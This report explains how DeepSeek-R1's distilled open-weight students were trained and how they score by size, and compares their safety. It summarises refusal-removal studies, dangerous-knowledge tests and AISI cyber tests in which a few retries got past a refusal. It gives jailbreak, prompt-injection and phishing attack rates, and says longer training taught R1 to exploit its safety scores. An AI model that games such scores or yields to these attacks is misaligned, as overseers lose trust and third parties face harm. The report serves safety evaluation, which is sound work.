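# Deploying open-weight reasoning models safely: distilled versions, model size and the division of responsibility

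## What a distilled open-weight reasoning model is and who handles it

A distilled open-weight reasoning model is a language model trained to imitate the written reasoning of another, usually larger, model. Anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. The best-studied examples are six models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, together with DeepSeek-R1, the large model whose reasoning they imitate (Willison, *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, 2025). R1 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's example of how to run it uses sixteen data-centre processors. The smallest of the six has 1.5 billion parameters and fits on a laptop. Developers distil models to make them cheaper to run, but DeepSeek trained the six small models differently from R1, so a safety finding about R1 may not hold for them.

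### Weights, reasoning and safeguards

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how probable each possible next token is, and training adjusts them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer may still keep the training data and code private, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source.

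Developers train language models in stages. Pre-training on a vast body of web pages and books produces a raw model, which continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning then teaches it to answer requests by training it on example requests paired with good replies. This is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which means training on fixed pairs of input and desired output. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that score well. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that, to train R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and turned the score $r_i$ of each answer into an "advantage"

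$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

so that training favours an answer only if it beats the average of its group.

A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Special markers separate the chain of thought from the answer, but the model generates both in the same way, token by token, as Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). The chain of thought can therefore contain dangerous instructions even when the answer is a refusal.

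Quantisation means storing the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Seventy billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding changes every weight a little, so test results for the original may not apply to the quantised model.

Protection against misuse can be trained into a model's weights or added outside them. A built-in safeguard is safety behaviour learned in training, such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb. A guardrail is a filter or rule outside the weights that screens inputs or outputs. DeepSeek runs a guardrail on its own service. A keyword list flags suspicious conversations, a second model (DeepSeek-V3) checks them against written safety standards, and the system can then retract the answer. Guo and colleagues tested R1 on 1,120 risky questions with and without this filter. The filter reduced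 the share of unsafe answers from 25.2 to 8.5 per cent and raised outright rejections from 5.6 to 27.3 per cent. People who download the weights don't get the filter, so the relevant test for them is a guardrail-free test, which evaluates the bare weights with all outside filters off.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that draw an unsafe response; lower is safer. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, count a response as unsafe if either the chain of thought or the answer is harmful, while Yamaguchi and colleagues score only the answer. The same model can look safer when only the answer is scored, so two published rates are comparable only if both studies count unsafe responses the same way. Lowering the rate can also increase over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Assurance, meaning evidence and argument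 that a given model is safe enough in a given use, has to address both unsafe responses and over-refusal.

### How distillation works

The developer of the new model, the student, first collects a large set of prompts. The older model, the teacher, answers each of them, often several times, and writes out its reasoning as it goes. The developer then discards the answers that are wrong or unreadable. What remains is a collection $D$ of prompts $x$ and answers $y$, on which the developer trains the student by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The student sees the prompt and the first part of the teacher's answer, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and incurs a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the token the teacher actually wrote:

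$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ for everything before it, and $N$ for the total number of answer tokens. The penalty is about 0.1 if the student gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty.

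The formula rewards only resemblance to the text in $D$ and has no separate term for safety or truth. The student is therefore trained to refuse harmful requests only if $D$ contains such refusals. Training on a set of solved equations teaches it to solve equations but does not pass on whatever safety behaviour the teacher has.

Two other procedures go by the name of distillation as well. In the older one the student matches the teacher's full probabilities in place of the single token the teacher happened to write. At each position the penalty is then

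$$\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. This carries more information per token, since it also records which alternatives the teacher nearly chose. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer itself, and the teacher grades it token by token according to how probable it finds each one. The student thus gets correction on its own mistakes, which it never does when it only reads finished answers by somebody else.

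Both of these procedures need the teacher's probabilities, which usually requires access to its weights, and they work most simply when teacher and student share a vocabulary. Imitating the teacher's text requires only its answers, so anyone who can collect them can train a student from any starting model, without the teacher's developer taking part or knowing.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

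DeepSeek used the plain form of distillation, which trains a model to imitate text. The source of that text matters a good deal for safety, and the order of events is easy to get wrong.

The teacher began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a raw model. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on a few thousand worked examples in a readable conversational style, then applied a first stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, proper format and consistent language. The resulting model wrote several solutions to each problem in a large set of reasoning problems. DeepSeek kept the correct ones, judging them by rule or by having DeepSeek-V3 compare them with a reference answer, and threw out chains of thought that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added roughly 200,000 samples of other tasks, such as writing, factual questions and translation, partly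 from DeepSeek-V3's training data, and then fine-tuned the teacher on the combined set.

The second stage of reinforcement learning, which included a safety reward, came only after this. For that reward, Guo and colleagues trained a scoring model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The safety score was based on the whole response, including the chain of thought, while the helpfulness score was based only on the final answer. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, but they used the helpfulness and safety scores only in the last 400, because longer training against such scores taught the model to exploit their flaws. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the same order of stages.

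DeepSeek fine-tuned each of the six students on the 800,000 samples for two to three passes. It applied no reinforcement learning, although Guo and colleagues expected that this would have made the students considerably better; they left that step to other researchers. Their summary of the distillation and the model card, the descriptive page that DeepSeek publishes with the weights, both describe the samples as generated with DeepSeek-R1. According to their more precise, detailed account of the data, the reasoning samples came from the intermediate model, before the safety reward had affected it. The students therefore copied their reasoning from a version of the teacher that had not yet gone through its documented safety training.

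The composition of the training set also supports this. It holds 804,745 samples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, about 20,500 in science and logic, and 177,812 labelled "general". The general samples make up 22 per cent of the samples but, because they are short, only about 6 per cent of the tokens, based on the average lengths that Guo and colleagues report. If every token counts equally in the loss, mathematics and code account for over nine-tenths of the student models' training.

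Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that no safety-specific training is on record for the students. That wording is right because DeepSeek may have included some refusals among the general samples it reused from DeepSeek-V3, and it has given no count of them. DeepSeek's own description does rule out a safety reward.

### Which starting models were raw

A student also inherits from its starting model, the exact model it was before distillation. If that model had already been instruction-tuned, it probably had safeguards that distillation could damage, while a raw model had few to lose. Judging how distillation affected safety therefore requires knowing which kind of model the student started from, and published accounts disagree about this.

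Guo and colleagues list the starting models in an appendix, and DeepSeek's model card has the same list:

| Student | Starting model | State before distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | raw, specialised in mathematics |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | raw, specialised in mathematics |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | raw |
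| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | raw |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | raw |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruction-tuned |

The Chinese company Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and Meta makes the Llama models. Both companies add "Instruct" to the names of their instruction-tuned versions. Only the last entry has that word in its name, which suggests that the others are base models. The licence notes on the card confirm this for the 8-billion-parameter student, listing its source as "Llama3.1-8B-Base".

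*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study from the telecommunications company China Unicom, however, lists the Instruct version as the origin of all six students. The chip maker NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the 8-billion-parameter student also names Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, although its entry for the 7-billion-parameter student agrees with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's paper and model card should take precedence because they agree with each other and come from the people who did the training. According to them, five of the students started from raw models and one from an instruction-tuned model.

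Inconsistent terminology probably explains part of the confusion. "Base model" can mean a raw pretrained model or whatever model somebody started from, and DeepSeek labels a column "Base Model" in a table that includes an Instruct version. Guo and colleagues also write that the students outperform their "original instruction-tuned counterparts", which a quick reader could take to mean that the students were built from those instruction-tuned models.

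The correction changes how to interpret a comparison between a student and an Instruct model. Testing Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and then the 70-billion-parameter student compares the same model before and after distillation. For the other five, DeepSeek tuned the student and Alibaba or Meta tuned the Instruct model of the same size, both from the same raw model. Comparing the two can still help somebody choose between them, but it does not show that distillation removed anything, because the student never had the Instruct model's safety training.

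### Other recipes for small reasoning models

Developers can distil models differently from DeepSeek. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, is a student of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model whose four-stage training included reinforcement learning, first for reasoning and then for general behaviour. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B skipped reinforcement learning and got its reasoning ability from distillation alone, both on answers the teacher had written and on-policy, with the teacher grading the student's own text. The R1 students also had no reinforcement learning of their own, but Qwen3-8B's training could pass on more of the teacher's behaviour because on-policy grading also covers the text a student tends to produce on its own.

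OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model released in August 2025. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe its safety training as deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies in its chain of thought. The model first undergoes supervised fine-tuning on examples that recall the relevant policy and apply it. It then undergoes reinforcement learning, in which a judge model that takes safety into account scores its answers. Safety is an explicit target in both stages, but it was not an explicit target in training either of the two distilled models, as far as their developers have documented.

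Li and colleagues tested 32 open models released between September 2023 and December 2025. The gpt-oss family was among the safest and the models distilled from R1 were among the most vulnerable. The researchers judged that training data and methods mattered more than size. But companies differ in more than how they train their models, so a ranking of model families cannot isolate the effect of distillation.

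### From the first developer to the user

Several organizations handle a distilled model before it reaches users. For the 70-billion-parameter R1 student, Meta developed the starting model, and DeepSeek developed both the teacher and the student. The teacher and student can also have different developers. *OpenR1 Distill 7B* describes a student that the machine-learning company Hugging Face trained on 350,000 verified pieces of reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, starting from a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

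Modifiers take published weights and change them. They may quantise a model, fine-tune it for a trade, or train its refusals away. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this last danger applies to any public model. Modifiers can also try to make a model safer. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and all six students on about 50,000 samples of safety and reasoning data and published the results under names ending in "Safe". A modifier who publishes altered weights becomes the developer of a new model, regardless of its name.

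A repository stores the weights and the model card for others to download; Hugging Face runs the best-known one. A host runs the weights as a service, so customers can send prompts without owning the hardware. The hosting company Featherless lists *unsloth/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B*, a copy of the 70-billion-parameter student published by the software company Unsloth, and gives its format as FP8, which uses 8 bits per weight. Meta, DeepSeek, Unsloth, Hugging Face and Featherless have all had a part in what the customer receives. NVIDIA packages the 7-billion-parameter student for customers and describes it as ready for commercial use, but states in the same entry that it neither owns nor developed the model.

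The deployer puts the model into a product or workflow, such as a bank's help desk, and decides which tasks to allow and which guardrails to add. The user is the person who interacts with the product, and may know only the name of the bank. One organisation can fill several of these roles. DeepSeek hosts R1 on its own website, behind its own filter. A hospital that downloads the 8-billion-parameter student and runs it on its own machines is both host and deployer, and has no filter unless it installs one.

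## What each model size can do

The six DeepSeek-R1-Distill models share a name, but on one American school mathematics contest the weakest solved 29 per cent of the problems and the strongest 73 per cent. If a supplier tells a hospital that a product "runs DeepSeek", the hospital has learned very little about what the model can do. It needs the exact model's name and test scores, and at least one of those tests repeated on the copy it will use. It can then test the model on its own work.

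### The published scores

DeepSeek ran the teacher and all six students through the same four tests. The figures in *DeepSeek-R1* are percentages of problems solved:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
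| Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The 2024 set has 30 problems, each with a whole number as its answer, so a program can mark it. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty, many of them much easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, with four options each. LiveCodeBench has programming-contest problems, which are marked by whether the model's program gives the right output. DeepSeek used problems collected between August 2024 and January 2025.

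Each score is an average over repeated attempts. For every problem DeepSeek drew $k$ answers from the model and calculated

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It drew 64 answers per problem for AIME and GPQA, 16 for MATH-500 and 8 for LiveCodeBench.

### Which skills hold up as size falls

Scores change little between 70 and 14 billion parameters. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student scores 2.6 points higher than the 70-billion one, a difference of less than one problem out of thirty. Below 14 billion, every score except MATH-500 drops steeply. The 8-billion-parameter student reaches 63 per cent of the teacher's score on AIME, 69 per cent on GPQA and 60 per cent on LiveCodeBench. The 1.5-billion-parameter student reaches 36, 47 and 26 per cent.

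The 8-billion student gets 10.9 per cent of MATH-500 problems wrong, twice as many as the 70-billion student and four times as many as R1. MATH-500 still looks like an exception because the 8-billion student's score is 92 per cent of R1's, but that is mostly because the test is easy for all these models.

A common explanation for such results is that small models learn patterns of reasoning more readily than factual knowledge. If so, small students should lose most on GPQA, which needs more factual knowledge than the other three tests. They do once the scores are corrected for guessing, though not on the raw figures. Random guessing among GPQA's four options scores 25 on average. After subtracting 25 from the teacher's and students' scores, the 8-billion-parameter student keeps only 52 per cent of the teacher's score and the 1.5-billion-parameter student 19 per cent.

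The students also differ in their starting models, so the fairest comparisons are between the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students, built on mathematical models, and between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students, built on general models. In each pair, the smaller student keeps the largest share of the larger one's score on MATH-500, followed by AIME, code and then science, after correcting for guessing. Contest programming depends more on reasoning than on facts, but scores on it fall almost as fast as those on science. The results therefore also fit a simpler explanation, that the students retain mathematics best because DeepSeek trained them mostly on mathematics.

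*DeepSeek-R1* also compares two models of the same size, both made from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one by reinforcement learning alone and the other, the student, on the teacher's written reasoning. The student scored 25.6 points higher on AIME and 17.0 higher on LiveCodeBench, but only 7.1 higher on GPQA. The teacher's reasoning helped far more with contest mathematics and code than with science, possibly because the training set contained little science.

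SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, would separate knowledge from reasoning better than GPQA does, but DeepSeek published no SimpleQA scores for the distilled models. Scores for larger models support the common explanation. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 were trained from the same base model, yet R1's AIME score is double V3's (79.8 against 39.2), while its SimpleQA score is only slightly higher (30.1 against 24.9). OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of o1, scores 80 per cent as high as o1 on AIME but only 15 per cent as high on SimpleQA. The explanation is probably right for rare facts, so a high mathematics score doesn't show that a model is suitable for a product that depends on them.

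### Small models of 2026 and long tasks

Parameter counts are a guide to ability only among models of the same generation. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 56.6 per cent on AIME 2025 for the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. The *First-step Evaluation Report*, an informal research log, gives 85.7 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model one-eighth that size. The newer model's training data may have included the contest's problems, which were public by then. But it also beat the original R1 on GPQA, with 76.1 per cent, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reports almost the same GPQA score for the Qwen model.

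The log also covers DeepSeek's large hosted reasoning model. The 4-billion-parameter model scored within 6 points of it on AIME 2025 and on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and within 8 on GPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard expert questions, the small model scored 11.5 per cent and the large one 23.1. Tests on which strong models score near the maximum understate the gap between small and large models.

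The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and has scored two sizes of Qwen 3.5. The larger has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of which are active for any one token, and the smaller has 35 billion, with 3 billion active. Alibaba's hosted copies score 146.1 and 144.9 respectively. The uncertainty interval around each score is about ten points wide, so the index cannot separate the two models, though this does not show that they are equally capable. The index does separate OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4, which scores 156.1, from the smallest model in its family, GPT-5.4 nano, which scores 146.2.

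Short-answer scores are also a poor guide to long tasks with tools, such as finding and repairing a fault in a large program. In DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, R1 had a much higher rating in programming contests (2,029 against 717), but Claude repaired slightly more of the real software faults in SWE-bench Verified (50.8 per cent against 49.2). *DeepSeek-R1* says that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. DeepSeek reported no SWE-bench results for the distilled models.

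*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports the same split between short and long tasks in a 2026 open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older. On a simulated company network, where the model must carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at such work. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a particular cyber skill or because they could not sustain a long plan.

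AISI compared large models, not different sizes within one family, so its results don't show how much worse a smaller version does on long tasks. A programmer commenting on *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 for routine coding, partly because they have to supervise it closely. This is one person's experience and can't replace a test.

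### Dangerous capability by size

A model that refuses dangerous questions can look as if it doesn't know the answers. To measure what lies behind the refusals, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, multiply two quantities:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but draw on knowledge close to what an attacker would need. The researchers compare the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as its first token, so they get an answer even from a model inclined to refuse. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model goes along with. The researchers had the 70-billion-parameter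 R1 student write the 1,111 requests they used.

Researchers then removed the refusals from instruction-tuned Llama-3 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55 to about 85 per cent, and removing refusals hardly changed it. Compliance was usually below 5 per cent beforehand and reached as much as 95 per cent afterwards. If the smallest and largest models both complied with 95 per cent of requests, their scores (accuracy multiplied by compliance) would be 0.52 and 0.81. At 5 per cent compliance, they would be 0.03 and 0.04. A test with refusals intact therefore hides nearly all the difference that size makes, which is why tests with refusals removed matter to anyone deciding on a release. Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters followed the same pattern.

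Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied much more often than the other Llama models before anyone had tampered with it. It was the starting model for the 70-billion-parameter R1 student.

Multiple-choice knowledge falls far short of the ability to build a weapon, and Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their product may overstate the danger if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. It could also understate the danger of a reasoning model, because the test takes the answer from the first token, before the model can write a chain of thought. The researchers did not test the distilled R1 models. The result is best read as a ranking within a model family, where larger models have more dangerous knowledge to offer once their refusals are removed. Some removal methods also damaged small models more than large ones, lowering the quality of the small models' answers to harmless questions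 by up to 30 percentage points. Another method caused almost no damage, so the effect is not a reliable safeguard.

Most of the more practical tests have been run on large models. In biology and chemistry, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the most capable models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports tests of chemical, biological and cyber capability on two sizes of an open-weight model, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The tests included versions fine-tuned to bring out the worst they could do, and the company placed both models in line with other open-weight models. It was judging its own product, and it mainly asked whether release would add to the risk from models already public, so the results don't establish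 how dangerous the models are in absolute terms.

The strongest open models can be of real help in cyberattacks and seldom refuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal. A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, at DeepSeek's advertised price, against roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker could afford to fail many times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ahead of every other open-weight model. Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks. For small models, the nearest thing to evidence is the cyber part of WMDP, where Dombrowski and colleagues again found that accuracy rose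 with model size.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models preview what anyone will be able to download some months later, and three groups have tried to measure the delay. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which measures general ability. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. The delay can be longer on a single skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reading photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

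In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, based on two open models and tests of cyber ability only. The open-weight GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In 2025 it measured a lag of six to ten months, so by its estimates the lag is shrinking. It cautions that this does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

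*How far behind are open models* reaches a less favourable result for open models. For each score level on 17 benchmarks, it records how many months passed between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. The delay was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten on those with private questions, and both delays had grown since R1 came out in January 2025. Its authors suspect that open-model developers let test questions into their training data or train towards the tests. They also note that researchers often run open models through third-party hosts to keep the questions private, and that a faulty host lowers the score. An AI model made the first selection of data points and the authors overruled it in places, so the exact months are less reliable than the difference between public and private tests.

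All these figures describe the largest open models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters, so they are not evidence that an 8-billion-parameter distilled model from January 2025 is only a few months behind any current model.

### How test results mislead

A test is contaminated if its questions appeared in the training data. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek deleted any training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, about six million texts in mathematics alone. The paper acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases and that tests from before 2024 may still be contaminated. DeepSeek also had no control over the data Alibaba and Meta used to train the starting models.

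AIME 2025 took place after DeepSeek had released the students, so it offers a check on their 2024 scores. Sun and colleagues ran the four Qwen students on both years' problems. The 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter students scored between 14 and 17 points lower on the 2025 set, while R1 lost about 5 by DeepSeek's own measurement. Either contamination or a weaker grasp of unfamiliar problems would explain the students' larger drop. In both cases, the 2025 scores are the better guide for a deployer, whose own problems will also be unfamiliar to the model.

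A reasoning model also needs a token limit high enough to let it finish its reasoning and answer. On contest mathematics from 2024, R1 generated an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens per answer in its tests. If a host stops the model at 8,000, it never answers the hardest problems, and the marking program counts them as wrong. AISI guarded against this by repeating its short tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, and the open models still matched the same closed ones.

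Small tests are noisy. Hugging Face makes this point about AIME 2024, with its 30 problems, and drew 64 answers to each. Sun and colleagues found that scores from 32 answers per problem still tended to differ by around a point from scores based on 64, and that the smallest student varied most. When they fixed the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the model happens to draw, a lucky seed sometimes put a small student level with a larger one. Extra answers help only so far. With $n$ problems and $k$ answers to each, the standard error of the average is about

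$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right)}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variation in difficulty between problems and $\sigma_w^2$ the variation between answers to the same problem. For a score near 50 per cent the two add up to 0.25, so one pass through 30 problems has a standard error of 9 points. If they are equal, 64 answers per problem reduce it only to 6.5. Only more problems will bring it down much further, although giving two models the same problems makes the difference between them more reliable than either score.

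Average scores also don't show how dependable a model is. A score of 50 per cent may come from a model that always solves half the problems, or from one that solves every problem half the time. The 8-billion-parameter student seems closer to the second. Its AIME average is 50.4, but it scored 80.0 when DeepSeek took the most frequent of 64 answers as final. That is higher than the 70-billion-parameter student's single-answer score of 70.0, but voting takes 64 times as many tokens as a single answer and works only where a program can tell that two answers agree. A supplier who compares one model's voted score with another's single-answer score is comparing different measures.

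The layout of the questions can noticeably affect benchmark scores. Some testing programs always put the correct option of a GPQA question in position A. Sun and colleagues found that moving the correct option or reordering the letters usually changed scores by more than 5 points. With the correct option in position A, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 67.4, above the 65.2 that DeepSeek published for the 70-billion-parameter one. Using different versions of the AIME question files changed scores by up to 3.9 points. Putting the instruction before the question, or splitting the model across two processors, changed them by less than 2 points.

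Prompting techniques that help other models can make these models perform worse. Adding worked examples to the prompt consistently lowered R1's scores, so DeepSeek recommends simply describing the problem and the desired output format. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and says it has probably underestimated them slightly. In tests for dangerous capabilities, underestimating a model is a more serious error than overestimating it, because an attacker may try harder than the tester did.

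### A minimum test set for choosing between 8B and 70B

In the published scores, the 70-billion-parameter student leads the 8-billion one by 16 to 20 points on every benchmark except MATH-500. Part of that lead may not come from size, because only the larger student started from an instruction-tuned model. A deployer doesn't have to settle the cause, but it does have to find out whether the lead holds in its own work, and five tests are enough for a first decision.

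| Test | How to run it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up check | GPQA Diamond with the options shuffled, 8 answers per question | If a score misses DeepSeek's 49.0 or 65.2 by more than about 3 points, look for a fault in the settings, the copy or the host |
| Own work | 200 unpublished tasks with known answers, 4 attempts each; record the average and the share solved every time | Whether the 70B student's lead is worth its cost |
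| Facts | 200 questions from the deployer's field, first without and then with the relevant documents | Whether supplying documents makes up for the 8B student's gaps |
| Long tasks | 30 complete jobs with the real tools; note the step at which each run fails | Whether either model can work without supervision |
| Dangerous knowledge | The WMDP questions, scored from the probabilities of A to D | How much more the 70B student could give away if its safeguards failed |

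Both student models should run with the quantisation and host the deployer will use, a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, and no worked examples in the prompt. Two hundred tasks are enough to reliably detect a gap of about ten points between the models, but thirty long jobs will reveal only a large gap. A deployer whose product doesn't use tools can skip the long jobs.

If the 8-billion-parameter student performs close enough to the larger model on the deployer's own tasks, it is the better choice because it is cheaper to run and contains less knowledge that could be used to cause harm. It may still be the better choice if it fails mainly on facts and recovers when given the relevant documents. If it often finds the right answer but not always, taking a vote among several answers may cost less than moving to the larger model. A current small model such as Qwen3.5-4B is worth including in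 the same trial because, on the published figures, it may beat both.

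## How distillation changes refusals and other safety behaviour

Larger distilled models contain more knowledge that could cause harm, and their refusals determine how much of that knowledge users can get. Several research groups have concluded that distillation weakens refusals. Their results support this for the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 model on most, but not all, English tests. The five smaller models were distilled from base models that had no comparable safety training to lose. Published comparisons for those five mostly reflect differences between DeepSeek's training and that of Alibaba and Meta, so they are weak evidence that distillation made the models less safe.

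### What each comparison isolates

A tester can set a student beside three other models:

| Compare the student with | What the difference measures | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| its own starting model | what distillation changed | a raw model continues text instead of answering, so many safety tests suit it badly |
| the instruction-tuned model of the same size | which of the two is safer to deploy | the two models had different training |
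| the teacher | how closely the student resembles the teacher | the two differ in size, starting model and later safety training |

Studies often treat a comparison with the same-size instruct model as a before-and-after test. Let $S$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Then

$$S_{\text{instruct}} - S_{\text{student}} = (S_{\text{instruct}} - S_{\text{raw}}) - (S_{\text{student}} - S_{\text{raw}})$$

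The gap in refusal rate between the instruct model and the student equals what instruction tuning added to the raw model minus what distillation added. Suppose the raw model refuses 10 per cent of harmful requests, the instruct model 90 per cent and the student 60 per cent. The student is 30 percentage points below the instruct model, even though distillation raised its refusal rate by 50 points. The 14-billion-parameter student started from Qwen2.5-14B, which never had the safety training of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the gap between the student and the instruct model can't all be damage from distillation. Only a test of the raw model would show how much of the gap is damage.

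The 70-billion-parameter student avoids this problem, because its starting model was itself an instruct model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

A gap between student and teacher is harder to interpret because R1 is almost ten times as large as the biggest student. R1 also went through its safety-reward training after an earlier version had generated the reasoning samples used to train the students.

### The student that had safeguards to lose

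Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, ran the 70-billion-parameter student, its starting model and its teacher through the same tests, along with o3-mini, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judged the responses. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. Prompt injection adds instructions to the input in order to override the model's assigned task. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses or successful attacks, converted where necessary from the safety rates in the paper:

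| Test (number of prompts) | Starting model | 70B student | R1 (teacher) | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies (5,694) | 47.1 | 54.0 | 48.4 | 29.9 |
| Help with cyberattacks (377) | 72.9 | 77.7 | 92.6 | 19.1 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter (500) | 29.6 | 56.8 | 50.4 | 4.6 |
| Targeted phishing (200) | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Jailbreaks (810) | 82.1 | 74.6 | 73.9 | 56.6 |
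| Prompt injection (251) | 25.1 | 39.0 | 40.2 | 15.5 |

The student did worse than its starting model on every test except jailbreaks, where its rate was 7.5 points lower. Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation compromised safety in all their tests, but their jailbreak result contradicts this. Safety worsened most on misuse of a code interpreter, a tool that lets the model run programs, where unsafe responses nearly doubled. The starting model already complied with almost half of the policy-breaking requests and carried out 96 per cent of the phishing tasks, so distillation could not have made phishing much worse.

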